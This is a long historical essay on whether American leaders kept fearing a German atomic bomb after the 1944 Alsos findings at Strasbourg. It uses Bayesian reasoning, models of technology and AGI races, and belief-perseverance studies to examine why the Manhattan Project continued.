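This sentence is the best single piece of evidence against the common story. While the war in Europe was still going on, exactly four months before the first American bomb test, the man in charge of the project wrote that Germany was behind. By writing "our conclusion", he implied that his office had reached this view before it had the papers. That is more consistent with the weak or reassuring reports of the previous two years than with a sudden change of mind in December.

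The wording is also cautious. A country that is behind in a race may still have a bomb programme, and evidence that "tends to confirm" a conclusion leaves some room for error. Groves may have had a practical reason for this caution. In January he had asked Bissell for more staff and equipment for the scientific mission, so it suited him to praise its work without suggesting that the work was finished. But he was just as careful in his memoirs, long after he needed anything from Bissell. He wrote there that Strasbourg had made his office much more confident that there was "little probability of any sudden nuclear surprise". Both documents support the view that Groves had some remaining doubt, but not that he rejected the finding.

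### The search for doubters

There is little evidence that anyone in Washington doubted the finding. Houghton writes that some people there wanted to capture all the remaining German uranium, laboratories and atomic scientists to remove any doubt, but he names none of them and cites no document for this. As he describes them, they thought Goudsmit was probably right and wanted to be certain.

Moe Berg's trip to Zurich is firmer evidence of remaining doubt. Houghton writes that Groves and Furman saw Heisenberg's lecture as a chance to confirm the Strasbourg results. Furman had helped to question the prisoners in Strasbourg and knew the finding at first hand. He would not have sent an armed agent to check a conclusion he regarded as certain. But he need not have thought an error likely, because the check took only one agent's evening and the possible error was enormous.

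The growth of the Alsos Mission at first seems to be stronger evidence of disbelief, because the mission had little obvious reason to expand if the main question was settled. On 16 December, six days after Goudsmit wrote of going home, the mission's advisory committee gave him and Pash a deputy each. In January the army assigned Alsos its own staff and equipment, which it had until then had to borrow from combat units. By February it had forward bases in Strasbourg and Aachen.

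Atomic research was only one of the Alsos mission's subjects. In *Robert Furman's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, recorded in 2008), Furman said that the mission had scientists from many fields, with "two or three atomic scientists" hidden among them. It also answered generals' questions about other German weapons. In September 1944 he had promised Groves to close the mission "as far as the project is concerned" once it was clear that Germany had made no progress. He was offering to withdraw the atomic staff, and the rest of the mission could have continued without them.

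The other part of the answer is the Soviet Union, which Houghton regards as the mission's main concern from early 1945. In his memoir, quoted at length in Isegoria's *The development of nuclear energy in Germany never got beyond the laboratory* (2025), Groves writes that Heisenberg was "worth more to us than ten divisions of Germans" when Germany collapsed, then explains how valuable he would have been to the Russians. An officer could therefore chase German physicists across Bavaria in May 1945 even if he believed they had never come close to a bomb.

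Someone might also have suspected that the Germans had planted the Strasbourg papers. American officials had already dismissed German physics journals as a trick, and Wellerstein, on his site Nuclear Secrecy, doubts that many people would have believed a denial from Heisenberg himself "without concrete proof". Officials this wary could easily have distrusted a hoard of reassuring letters. Houghton mentions no such suspicion in his account of how Bush, Smith and Groves received the finding, but for this he relies mostly on the memoirs of men who had accepted the papers, which could easily leave out a sceptic. Bush may have raised the possibility when he questioned Goudsmit, but it remains unclear whether anyone seriously believed it.

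### Gerard Kuiper's letter

Gerard Kuiper, a Dutch-born astronomer on the Alsos Mission, is the only apparent doubter identified by name and date. He had spent much of the war working on radar countermeasures at Harvard, in a laboratory run by Frederick Terman. On 13 March 1945, three days before Groves wrote to Bissell, Kuiper told Terman that he was surprised to see American senators predicting that the war would end within days. He thought it wiser to worry about the chance of losing it "if certain high explosives are developed in time". He added that this possibility might be one reason the Germans were not giving in, and that few people around him expected an immediate collapse.

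The Rider Institute, which argues in its compilation that Germany had a nuclear weapon, presents this letter as proof that Kuiper and other Alsos members were deeply concerned about a German nuclear programme on the verge of success. The letter supports much less than that. Kuiper did not mention uranium, atoms or Heisenberg, or say that anyone else shared his worry. He reported that his colleagues expected the fighting to continue, which many people expected in March 1945 for ordinary military reasons.

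Kuiper may still have meant an atomic bomb. He could not have named one in a letter to a colleague outside the project, and "certain high explosives" sounds like a careful way to refer to something both men might guess at. But the phrase could also mean a new chemical explosive, or a better warhead for the rockets that Germany was then firing at London and Antwerp. Whichever he meant, he thought the Germans had yet to develop the weapon, so he was not claiming that they were ahead.

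It is also unclear whether he knew about Goudsmit's conclusion. As an astronomer who worked on radar, he had no obvious need to be told, even if he belonged to the same mission. If he did mean an atomic bomb, he may have doubted the finding three months after Strasbourg, or he may never have heard it, but the letter cannot show which.

### What scientists at Los Alamos and Chicago heard

Groves had a strong reason to pass good news to his scientists. Furman recalled that when he joined the project in late 1943, the scientists were so afraid of a German bomb that they "wouldn't concentrate on their work". Part of his job was to collect information that would calm them and get them back to their laboratories. He dealt with the leading scientists at each site: Arthur Compton in Chicago, Harold Urey in New York, Ernest Lawrence in California and Robert Oppenheimer, director of the bomb laboratory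 at Los Alamos. They suggested that he obtain German journals, which he did mainly through Switzerland. They read the journals and passed their comments to others.

Some project scientists tested samples from Europe themselves. After Allied troops took the bridge at Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, in September 1944, Groves had Furman collect water from the Rhine, because a German atomic plant upstream would probably have made the river radioactive. Furman sent several bottles to Chicago and, as a joke, added some French wine with a note asking the laboratory to test that too. The water was not radioactive, but the wine was slightly radioactive, and the scientists there seriously insisted that he send more. Furman's men traced it to a vineyard whose soil contained traces of uranium or something similar. At least a few people in Chicago therefore knew, two months before Strasbourg, that one search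 for a German plant had found nothing.

Furman also claimed that the Alsos reports circulated much more widely than this. He told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that his office "got it out to all the scientists on the project", and that they were somewhat relieved to learn there was probably no German project. If he was right, the common story is wrong about the scientists as well as the leaders.

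There are good reasons not to take him literally. He was speaking more than sixty years later and gave no dates. In the same interview he said that the British had told the Americans from the beginning that Germany had no project, which is hard to reconcile with the British search for one throughout the war. He also described Groves's rule that "you only gave a person what he needed to know to do his job". Furman followed it so strictly that he did not discuss his work with John Lansdale, the security chief in the same small office. A staff this secretive is unlikely to have sent intelligence reports to every scientist. Furman more likely told the laboratory leaders, as he had done with the journals, and they decided what to repeat.

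The evidence from Los Alamos that can be dated is consistent with a partial leak of this kind. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist there, left the project in December 1944 after hearing that there was no German bomb. Philip Morrison, another project physicist, wrote letters between 2 December 1944 and 22 February 1945 that ended up in the American intelligence files on Germany. But Morrison was helping with the intelligence work, so his access is weak evidence of what his colleagues knew.

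There is even less evidence for Chicago. The *Franck Report*, which James Franck and six colleagues there signed in June 1945, discusses at length how soon other countries could catch up with America, with Russia as the main example, and warns that secrecy would protect an American lead for a few years at most. Germany had surrendered a month earlier, so the signatories would have stopped worrying about a German bomb by then, whatever they had heard in the winter. Many Chicago scientists may well have believed in a German lead until the spring of 1945, but there is no evidence that they still did after being told otherwise.

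### How secrecy kept the fear alive

Compartmentalisation, the rule that each person learns only what their job requires, probably helped the fear of a German bomb persist after the evidence against it was found. The fear had spread between 1939 and 1942, when physicists could still write to one another and compare what they knew of Heisenberg and Hahn. The evidence against it came in the last months of 1944, under Groves's rules. A metallurgist could shape plutonium without knowing what Goudsmit had read in Strasbourg, so under those rules nobody had a reason to tell him. Groves recalled, in the memoir that Isegoria reprints, that most American scientists pleaded with him to relax the restrictions.

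The effect must have varied from place to place. Furman said that Groves had to let the scientists at Los Alamos talk among themselves because they could not solve their problems otherwise, and one informed person there could easily tell others. News would have spread much more slowly at the large plants in Tennessee and Washington state. Most of the workers there did not know they were helping to build a bomb, so they could not have had an opinion about a German one.

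Secrecy also hindered the people responsible for judging the threat. According to the Nuclear Museum, the army could not tell its own intelligence officers anything about atomic energy, so they could not assess German progress. This was one reason for creating Alsos, but Alsos worked under the same restrictions. In September 1944 General Kenneth Strong, Eisenhower's British intelligence chief, arranged for Pash to operate in the British sector without explaining the mission to anyone else on the British staff. An officer who helped Pash find uranium would have learned that the Americans were worried, but probably not that their concern had later ended.

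In October 1945 Todos Odarenko, an American physicist from Bell Telephone, interviewed Georg Stetter and his colleagues from the University of Vienna, who were then living near Zell am See in the Austrian Alps. They had worked on a reactor, which the Germans called the *Uranmotor*, or uranium engine. Stetter's group told Odarenko that they could complete their work in three to six months if they could return to Vienna and get uranium. Odarenko took this to mean an atomic bomb, and warned his superiors not to dismiss the claim too readily.

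Odarenko admitted in the same report that he had not worked closely on atomic energy and could not fully evaluate what he had heard, so he looked at how other people treated the group. Charles Smyth, a chemist from Alsos, had visited it repeatedly and wanted the authorities to keep it under strict watch, and the Russians were interested in several of its members. Odarenko concluded that the scientists must be important. But Smyth may have wanted them watched because the Russians were interested, and displaced scientists who hoped to go home had a reason to make their work sound nearly finished. Someone who knew what Oak Ridge and Hanford had cost would have seen that a few physicists could not build a bomb in six months with the equipment they had left in Vienna.

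A scientist or an intelligence officer may have gone on fearing Germany because of this kind of ignorance, but Groves and Bush knew both what a bomb required and what Alsos had found, so ignorance cannot explain their decisions.

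## When it is reasonable to doubt a report that no rival exists

Groves could have accepted Goudsmit's conclusion, kept some doubt about it and carried on with the bomb without making an error of reasoning. The right amount of doubt after a negative finding depends on how strongly a person believed beforehand that a rival existed, and on how easily the search could have missed a real programme. The right action also depends on how serious the consequences of being wrong would be.

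### How much one report should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before the report × (probability of the report if the programme exists ÷ probability of the report if it does not)

Suppose an official is 90 per cent sure that a rival has a secret bomb programme, which is odds of 9 to 1. Investigators search and find nothing. If the programme exists, the search finds nothing 20 per cent of the time, because the rival has hidden the work well or the investigators have looked in the wrong places. If there is no programme, the search finds nothing 95 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm the other 5 per cent. The official multiplies the odds of 9 to 1 by 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, and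 gets odds of 1.9 to 1, a probability of 65 per cent.

So this official should still think the programme probably exists, even after a fairly good search has found nothing. Each further report of the same quality multiplies the odds that it exists by 0.21 again, if the reports are independent.

| Independent reports that found nothing | Probability that the programme exists |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
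| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 28.5% |
| 3 | 7.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 0.4% |

These figures are invented, and different ones would change the answer a good deal. If a search would miss a real programme 60 per cent of the time, one report lowers the official's belief only from 90 to 85 per cent. Bush's 1942 search for enlarged German power stations was one of these weaker searches. The official's initial belief matters just as much. The report that lowered one official's belief from 90 to 65 per cent would lower another's from 50 to 17 per cent, so two people can agree about how good a search was and still disagree about whether the rival exists.

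### Reports that share a weakness

Multiplying by 0.21 for every report is correct only if the searches would fail for separate reasons. Suppose the whole 20 per cent comes from one cause, a deception good enough to fool any investigator. If it fooled the first investigators, it will also fool the second. Their report then gives the official no new reason to doubt that the programme exists, and the probability never falls below 65 per cent, however many reports arrive.

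A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a deception that would fool everyone, and the rest of the 20 per cent is ordinary bad luck that differs from one search to the next. After two reports, the official's estimate is then 53 per cent instead of 28.5, and no number of further reports takes it below 51. To reach 1 per cent by collecting such reports, the official would first have to be confident that the chance of a complete deception was less than one in a thousand.

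Sources can share a weakness even when nobody is being deceptive. Rosbaud's news from Berlin, the remarks of German visitors to the Norwegian plant, the papers in German journals and the Strasbourg letters all came from physicists. Those sources would have looked the same if the army had been running a separate project that these physicists had never heard of. Moe Berg's evening with Heisenberg had this weakness too. The size of the Haigerloch reactor and the discovery of the missing Belgian uranium, still in its barrels, were stronger evidence than another reassuring letter would have been, because they did not depend on what any physicist knew or chose to reveal.

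### Acting on a small probability

An official who has settled on a probability still has to decide whether to go on with the work. A simple rule is to continue while

probability that the rival programme exists × loss if the rival wins > cost of continuing

If losing the race would be 100 times as bad as continuing, the official should stop only when the probability of a rival falls below 1 per cent. Four independent reports that no rival exists leave it at 1.7 per cent, so the official needs a fifth.

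After two reports, the official thinks there is probably no rival programme but can still reasonably continue, because the expected loss from stopping is more than 28 times the cost of going on. Anyone who inferred from this decision that the official believed in a rival would be wrong. For the same reason, the fact that the Manhattan Project kept its pace in 1945 is by itself weak evidence that its leaders still believed in a German bomb.

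The rule should count only costs still to come. Letting money already spent weigh in favour of going on is a form of what psychologists call escalation of commitment. The rule should also count only the loss that continuing could prevent. An American bomb could deter a German attack or be used to retaliate, but it couldn't stop Germany from building a bomb. If winning the race would avert only half of the harm, the threshold doubles to 2 per cent and four reports are enough.

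The size of the loss from coming second matters most and is the hardest part to estimate. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to AGI, it becomes rational for governments to drop their safety rules for speed when they see that loss as infinite. The probability that a rival exists would then have to fall to zero before stopping made sense, and no negative finding can lower it that far. A government in that position may keep collecting intelligence about its rival, but the intelligence no longer bears on whether to race.

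### What racing costs and how a rival responds

So far the expected loss from continuing has included only money and effort, but racing can also do harm. If it brings a 10 per cent chance of a disaster as bad as losing, the expected loss from continuing is 11 times as large, and the threshold rises from 1 to 11 per cent. Three negative reports would then justify stopping, instead of five.

For AI, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that this harm is large. A racing developer has less time to study systems at each level of capability before building stronger ones, and finds it harder to hold back when tests suggest that the next system will be unsafe. Competition also moves people and computing from safety research to capability work and fending off rivals. Racing therefore shrinks the technical safety research that its supporters usually expect to make the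 race safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Secrecy also makes it harder for each side to find out that the other is not racing.

*Strategic Preemption* gives a reason not to count this harm at all. In its model, a catastrophe would hurt both players, whoever caused it. Each player reasons that if it holds back, the other will go ahead and run the same risk. Since the risk is the same either way, the players race however large the catastrophe would be. But this argument works only if there is another player who will go ahead. If there is no rival programme, stopping removes the danger altogether. A negative finding therefore lowers the probability of losing and also means that the harm from a catastrophe has to be counted again.

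The simple rule also ignores how the decision could affect the rival's programme. A country that sees another racing may start its own programme, making a mistaken belief in a race come true. How a rival responds depends on how hostile and how capable it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states deciding whether to deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. In the model, when the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up.

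Slowing down is also risky if the rival can hide its work. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that agree to pace their research but can see each other's progress only when a system is deployed. A longer delay before deployment lets a firm build a larger lead by cheating before its competitor reacts, which makes cheating more tempting.

### Models of races with incomplete information

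In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman asked whether a race is safer when the competitors know more about each other. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

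A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model assumes that the teams reach an equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing its choice alone. When none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than seeing another team win, where e is the level of enmity. The cut also adds a disaster risk of ε in the one case out of n in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so safety falls with more enmity or more teams. Safety rises with μ because a small cut in precautions seldom changes who wins when capabilities differ widely.

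Knowledge generally makes this race more dangerous. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster when nobody knows any team's capability, 33 per cent when each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent when every capability is public. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that knows a competitor is close behind takes risks to stay ahead. But when enmity and μ are both low, making every capability public is safer than having each team know only its own. With both set at 0.5, the risk is 50 per cent when nobody knows any team's capability, 78 per cent when each team knows only its own, and 67 per cent when every capability is public.

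These figures are averages over every possible gap between the teams. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to the maximum of 1. A leader therefore takes full precautions if it learns that its nearest rival is far behind. The danger comes from learning that the rival is close, and the news from Strasbourg was that Germany was far behind.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the best team always wins. In their model of two states, the stronger one is only more likely to win, and how much more likely depends on a quantity they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 in capability minus safety gives a 62 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 5, and 88 per cent when it is 20.

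Races in this model are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, because cutting corners then does more to improve the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether better information helps. States that learn each other's capabilities compete less if those capabilities are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they are close. The calming effect is stronger when decisiveness is low. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is safer up to a decisiveness of about 6, and private knowledge is safer above that. Risk also rises if the loser runs dangerous tests during the race, since each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

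The historical cases illustrate the model but don't really test it. The space race fits well. The United States underestimated Soviet progress and gave its own satellite low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, then launched one within four months. South Africa is meant to show that a state close to its rivals can avoid a race by hiding its progress. It secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990, and no rival raced to match it, but it was never close to the superpowers in nuclear capability.

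Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite the first American bomb test, which went ahead although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had calculated that this was improbable. Uncertainty about Germany cannot explain why the Americans accepted any remaining risk in July 1945, two months after Germany had surrendered.

Both models assume that the competitors are racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues list this among their assumptions, along with the assumption that both sides agree on how decisive the race is. They point out that a state may cut corners if it thinks its rival believes the race to be highly decisive, even if it does not believe so itself. The models can show what a state should do on learning that a rival is near or far, but not how sure it should be that a rival exists.

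### Mirror-imaging and misperception

An official who applies Bayes' rule correctly can still go wrong by starting from bad estimates. Mirror-imaging, or judging a rival by oneself, can distort more than one of these estimates. In 1942 it raised the Allies' starting belief in a German bomb. Later, officials who knew how well the Manhattan Project hid its factories might easily have assumed that Germany could hide factories equally well. They would then have overestimated the chance that a search would miss a real programme, and found every negative report less convincing.

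Mirror-imaging can also make a rival look weaker than it is. Heisenberg at first doubted the news of Hiroshima, perhaps because he assumed that other countries' projects had the same limits as Germany's.

In 1976 the political scientist Robert Jervis described a different error. As Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise his view, states can be too pessimistic about the intentions behind a rival's arms build-up. This pessimism affects the belief that the rival wants a decisive weapon at all, whereas mirror-imaging mostly affects the belief that it is making an all-out effort. A search of laboratories and uranium stores can correct a mistake about effort without reducing the fear of the rival's intentions, so officials may accept that the rival has no programme now but still expect it to start one soon.

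### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Psychologists have tested whether people give up a belief when its basis disappears. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (1975), Ross, Lepper and Hubbard reported two experiments, with 60 female high-school students and 144 female undergraduates. The task was to tell real suicide notes from false ones. The experimenters told participants that they had done well or badly, and later revealed that the results had been assigned at random beforehand. Participants understood and accepted this, but those told they had done well still rated their ability more highly than those told they had done badly. Observers who had watched them made the same mistake about them. A fuller "process" debriefing, which discussed how such impressions persist, generally removed the effect.

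Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, found the same with beliefs about the world. They gave Stanford students two invented case histories, which suggested either that firefighters who take risks do better at the job or that they do worse. The students wrote an explanation of the pattern, and the researchers then told most of them that the cases were fictitious. The students also estimated how much more often good firefighters would choose the risky option than bad ones. Estimates from the students who had read opposite cases differed by 66 percentage points among those who had not been told the cases were fictitious, and still differed by 37 points among those who had.

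Anderson and colleagues suspected that the explanations sustained the belief. A person who has worked out why something should be true still has those reasons after the evidence is gone. The Allies had many such reasons. Germany had Heisenberg, a strong chemical industry and a dictator who could order whatever he liked, and none of these depended on the traveller's tale of a German chain reaction that had alarmed Szilard and Compton.

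The comparison has an important limit. Anderson and colleagues noted that it is usually hard to say how far a challenged belief should move. Their experiments avoid this problem because the participants lost all of their evidence, and so should have returned to their starting beliefs. The Strasbourg findings did not remove all the evidence for a German bomb. Germany really had banned uranium sales and taken over Debye's institute. An official who still had some doubt in 1945 was weighing new evidence against old evidence that remained true.

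More recent studies suggest that a good explanation corrects false beliefs much better than a bare retraction. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, misled participants about details of a filmed theft. Some still believed the false details a week after a standard debriefing, but a fuller debriefing that named each false detail eliminated the effect. In *Debriefing works*, a follow-up to an experiment with false news stories, participants believed the stories less a week after a detailed debriefing, although some still "remembered" the events. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, compared three remedies on 251 people. Counter-speech worked better than training people to recognise the bias or having them explain why the opposite might be true.

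### Judging evidence by its conclusion

Real intelligence is more often mixed than made up. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper tested how people treat mixed evidence, in an experiment that Guess and Coppock (2020) describe in detail. From 151 Stanford undergraduates they selected 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other finding that they do not. The students rated how convincing each study was on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the first study 1.4 and the second −1.8, while opponents gave them −2.1 and 0.1. Afterwards, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty, by 1.5 points on average, and opponents said they had become more hostile to it, by 1.7.

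The experiment had no control group and relied on people's own accounts of how their views had changed, which weakens its apparent finding that mixed evidence drives the public further apart. Guess and Coppock repeated it with 118 people online and got the same pattern. But when they randomly assigned other people to read different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they had read. According to their review, no replication of the original design has found the two sides moving apart when it measured attitudes before and after instead of asking people how they had changed. *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993) had also found polarization in the changes that people reported.

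Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, disagree. In two experiments on gun control and affirmative action, their participants argued against claims that contradicted their views, uncritically accepted claims that supported them, and ended up with stronger attitudes, especially if their views had been strong to begin with. Researchers therefore still dispute whether contrary evidence can strengthen the belief it contradicts, but it is much better established that people rate such evidence as weaker. Ditto et al. (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, combined many experiments and found a modest average effect, a correlation of about 0.25, which was nearly the same for American liberals and conservatives.

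People who rate the same evidence differently because of their prior beliefs need not be biased. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that people who evaluate evidence without bias can still move further apart in their beliefs. Suppose two officials each think a search is equally likely to have been sound, like the one in the worked example, or worthless, so that it would have found nothing whether or not a rival programme existed. One begins 90 per cent sure that a programme exists, the other 10 per cent. When the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives a 22 per cent chance that it was sound for the believer and 47 per cent for the sceptic. The believer has good reason to trust the search much less, but both should now think a programme less likely than before, the believer at 85 per cent and the sceptic at 6.

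A clearer sign of bias is a belief that no result could lower. In the worked example, a search that found something would raise the official's belief from 90 to 99 per cent. A search that found nothing must then lower it, because the average of the beliefs after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal the starting belief. American officials came close to breaking this rule when they dismissed the German physics journals as a trick. If they would also have taken silence in the journals as a sign of secret work, nothing in the journals could have counted as evidence against a German bomb.

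## Why the work went on after the German threat was gone

Doubt about Goudsmit's conclusion could justify the American project only until Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945. The first bomb test was still ten weeks away and the attack on Hiroshima three months away, so the people in charge must have had other reasons to continue. They were at war with Japan, expected trouble with the Soviet Union, and had spent nearly $2 billion on the project. All of these reasons existed before Alsos reached Strasbourg, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered afterwards.

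### Japan becomes the target

Nineteen months before Strasbourg, the Military Policy Committee, the small group that supervised the project, discussed where to drop the first bomb. According to the minutes, the general view was that the best target would be a Japanese fleet in the harbour at Truk, a naval base in the Pacific. General Wilhelm Styer suggested Tokyo, but others wanted a target in deep water, so that the bomb would be hard to salvage if it failed to explode. The committee preferred Japan because the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn anything from a bomb they recovered.

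Makhijani (1995), in *“Always” the target?*, dates this meeting to 5 May 1943 and takes it as evidence that planners already assumed Japan would be the target. He also calls the discussion "a blue-sky exercise", which fits the minutes better. The committee settled nothing, and American aircraft had wrecked the base at Truk long before a bomb was ready. Still, the minutes show that the committee discussed a Japanese target before the German threat had gone, so Japan did not simply replace Germany afterwards.

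They do not show that the fear of Germany was a pretence. The committee wanted to keep a dud out of German hands because it thought German physicists might copy it, and at the same meeting it discussed the destruction of the Norwegian heavy water plant. Its members could believe that they were racing Germany and still expect to use the bomb on Japan. In March 1942 Bush had given Roosevelt two reasons to take the work seriously: a successful bomb might decide the war, and it would be very dangerous if the enemy built one first. Only the second depended on a German programme.

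Plans for using the bomb against Germany stayed vague. A committee warned in an August 1943 report that in a long war Germany might have a bomb first, and that the United States might have to "stand the first punishing blows" before it could reply. Later that year Captain William Parsons, who ran the project's ordnance work, chose the B-29 to carry the bomb. The project's official historians, Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, inferred that Japan was already the target, because the air force never intended the B-29 for Europe. Makhijani accepts this, but he also reports that General Henry Arnold, who commanded the air force, insisted on an American aircraft when Groves mentioned the British Lancaster as a substitute in March 1944. This simpler motive makes the choice of the B-29 weak evidence about the target.

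During 1944 American leaders began to speak of the race with Germany in the past tense. In January Groves agreed with the British that Germany was unlikely to use an atomic weapon, though he would not consider the question closed while reports of German uranium remained unexplained. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) compares two briefings that Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, gave to members of Congress. In February Stimson told them that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". In June he said that the project *had been* in a serious race with Germany at the start. Wellerstein points out that Stimson was by then using the German threat to justify what the project had already done. This was six months before Goudsmit read the Strasbourg papers.

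In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York, that when a bomb was ready they might use it against the Japanese "after mature consideration". A few days later Roosevelt asked Bush, his chief adviser on the project, whether to actually use the bomb on Japan or only test it in America and threaten to use it. By then the original reason for building it, the German threat, was losing its force. Bush replied that they could leave the question for a long time, and Roosevelt agreed. Wellerstein (2016), in *FDR and the bomb*, finds that neither Roosevelt nor his successor, Harry Truman, ever held the careful discussion that Bush had postponed.

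In late December 1944, Roosevelt had still not ruled out using the bomb on Germany. Groves later recalled that the president asked him then whether one could be ready for use there soon. Groves said it could not, mainly because no bomb would exist before the summer. If Groves remembered the conversation correctly, Roosevelt did not know what his own planners expected.

This makes it hard to believe the best-known statement about the target. On 23 April, Groves (1945) wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Two days later, Stimson used the memorandum to brief Truman, who had been president for less than two weeks and knew almost nothing about the project. The word "always" made a plan that had developed over two years look like settled policy from the start. Wellerstein's account of a gradual shift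 explains more of the evidence, including Roosevelt's question in December.

Most of the scientists did not know that the leaders had largely changed the purpose of the work. In February 1995 Makhijani showed or described the 1943 minutes to several of them. Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, was amazed and said he had believed until the German surrender that Germany was the first target. Glenn Seaborg, whose team first isolated plutonium, remembered thinking the same in 1944. David Hawkins, the laboratory's wartime historian, did not recall any talk of targets among the scientists until well into 1945.

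### The case for finishing the bomb

Groves always denied that the end of the German threat raised any question about continuing. In *Atomic Bomb*, an interview he gave in 1963, he said that Stimson had ordered him to use atomic energy to end the war sooner and so save American lives. Those orders gave him no reason to stop when Germany dropped out of the war, because Japan was still fighting. His April 1945 memorandum is consistent with this. In its opening section, on the purpose of the bomb, he wrote that it should help to win "the present war more quickly" and did not mention Germany.

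The war with Japan was a real reason to continue, whatever Germany was doing. Groves put American losses in the Pacific at about 250 men a day, or about 7,500 a month. He also said that an invasion of Japan would have caused between 250,000 and a million casualties. Historians dispute figures that high, and some of the military planners' estimates from June 1945 were much lower. But even the lower estimates were in the tens of thousands, and a weapon with a fair chance of preventing such losses was worth finishing.

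The bomb was also close to completion. In April 1945 Groves expected the first uranium bomb by about 1 August and plutonium bombs every ten days from late August. Construction at Hanford was essentially over. Under the rule for stopping a race, only future costs matter, and by then the most expensive part of the work was done. An official who had never heard of a German programme and ignored the money already spent could reasonably have decided to finish.

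This argument is a much weaker reason for starting the project. In 1942 the bomb was a speculative weapon that competed with ships, aircraft and tanks for scarce labour and materials, and nobody thought Japan was about to build one. Without the fear of Germany, Roosevelt might well have left the project at the research stage. The United States built the factories because it mistakenly believed it was in a close race with Germany, and once they were nearly ready, the war with Japan was enough to justify using them.

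How to use the bomb was a separate question from whether to finish it. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States each needed the other's consent to use it against another country. The minutes of the Combined Policy Committee (1945), which managed the partnership, record that Britain agreed on 4 July to its use against Japan. The British representative added that Churchill might wish to discuss the subject with Truman at their coming meeting. By then the governments were discussing only the bomb's use, and no one at that level was proposing to stop making it.

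### The Soviet Union as the next rival

Groves said in 1963 that he had realised almost from the start that he must keep the project's secrets from Russia as well as from Germany and Japan. When the interviewer suggested that he had seen Russia as the enemy, he corrected this to a future enemy. He also gave a broader reason, that the American people had paid for the work and he had no right to give it to any other nation. He was speaking during the Cold War, when it suited him to have foreseen it. But his memorandum of April 1945 shows that the concern was real during the war. He reported in it that the Russians had been trying to get information about the project since early 1943, partly through spies.

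The clearest evidence of this new rivalry is the American bombing of the Auer company's works at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, which processed uranium for the German project. The town lay in the zone that the Allies had assigned to the Soviet Union, and Alsos had no hope of reaching it first. On 15 March 1945, a force of 612 American bombers dropped 1,684 tons of bombs on the works. Groves wrote in his memoirs that he had asked for the raid to keep the plant from the Russians, and that a simultaneous attack on the German army's headquarters at Zossen helped to hide the raid's purpose.

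The raid took place the day before he wrote to General Bissell that the Germans were behind. Soviet troops were then about 40 miles from Berlin, and a uranium plant could not have affected the war in the few weeks Germany had left. Fear of a German bomb explains this raid less well than it explains any other operation against German atomic sites.

In south-western Germany the Americans were competing with France. Hechingen and Haigerloch, where Heisenberg's group had moved, lay in the path of the French army and in territory that France was to occupy. Groves did not want the French to capture the laboratories, partly because Joliot-Curie was a communist. American planners prepared Operation Harborage, in which a large force, including airborne troops, would cut across in front of the French, seize the sites and remove or destroy what it found. German resistance collapsed so quickly that Pash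 needed only a battalion of combat engineers. His men took the scientists and their materials in late April, leaving little for the French.

The Belgian uranium ore near Stassfurt was also in the future Soviet zone. John Lansdale, Groves's security chief, led the party that went to collect it. He recalled that when an officer worried about how the Russians would react, General Omar Bradley said, "To hell with the Russians." Trucks carried the ore west before the Soviet army arrived. On 23 April, the same date as his memorandum to Stimson, Groves told General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, that capturing the ore seemed to remove any possibility of a German atomic bomb in this war.

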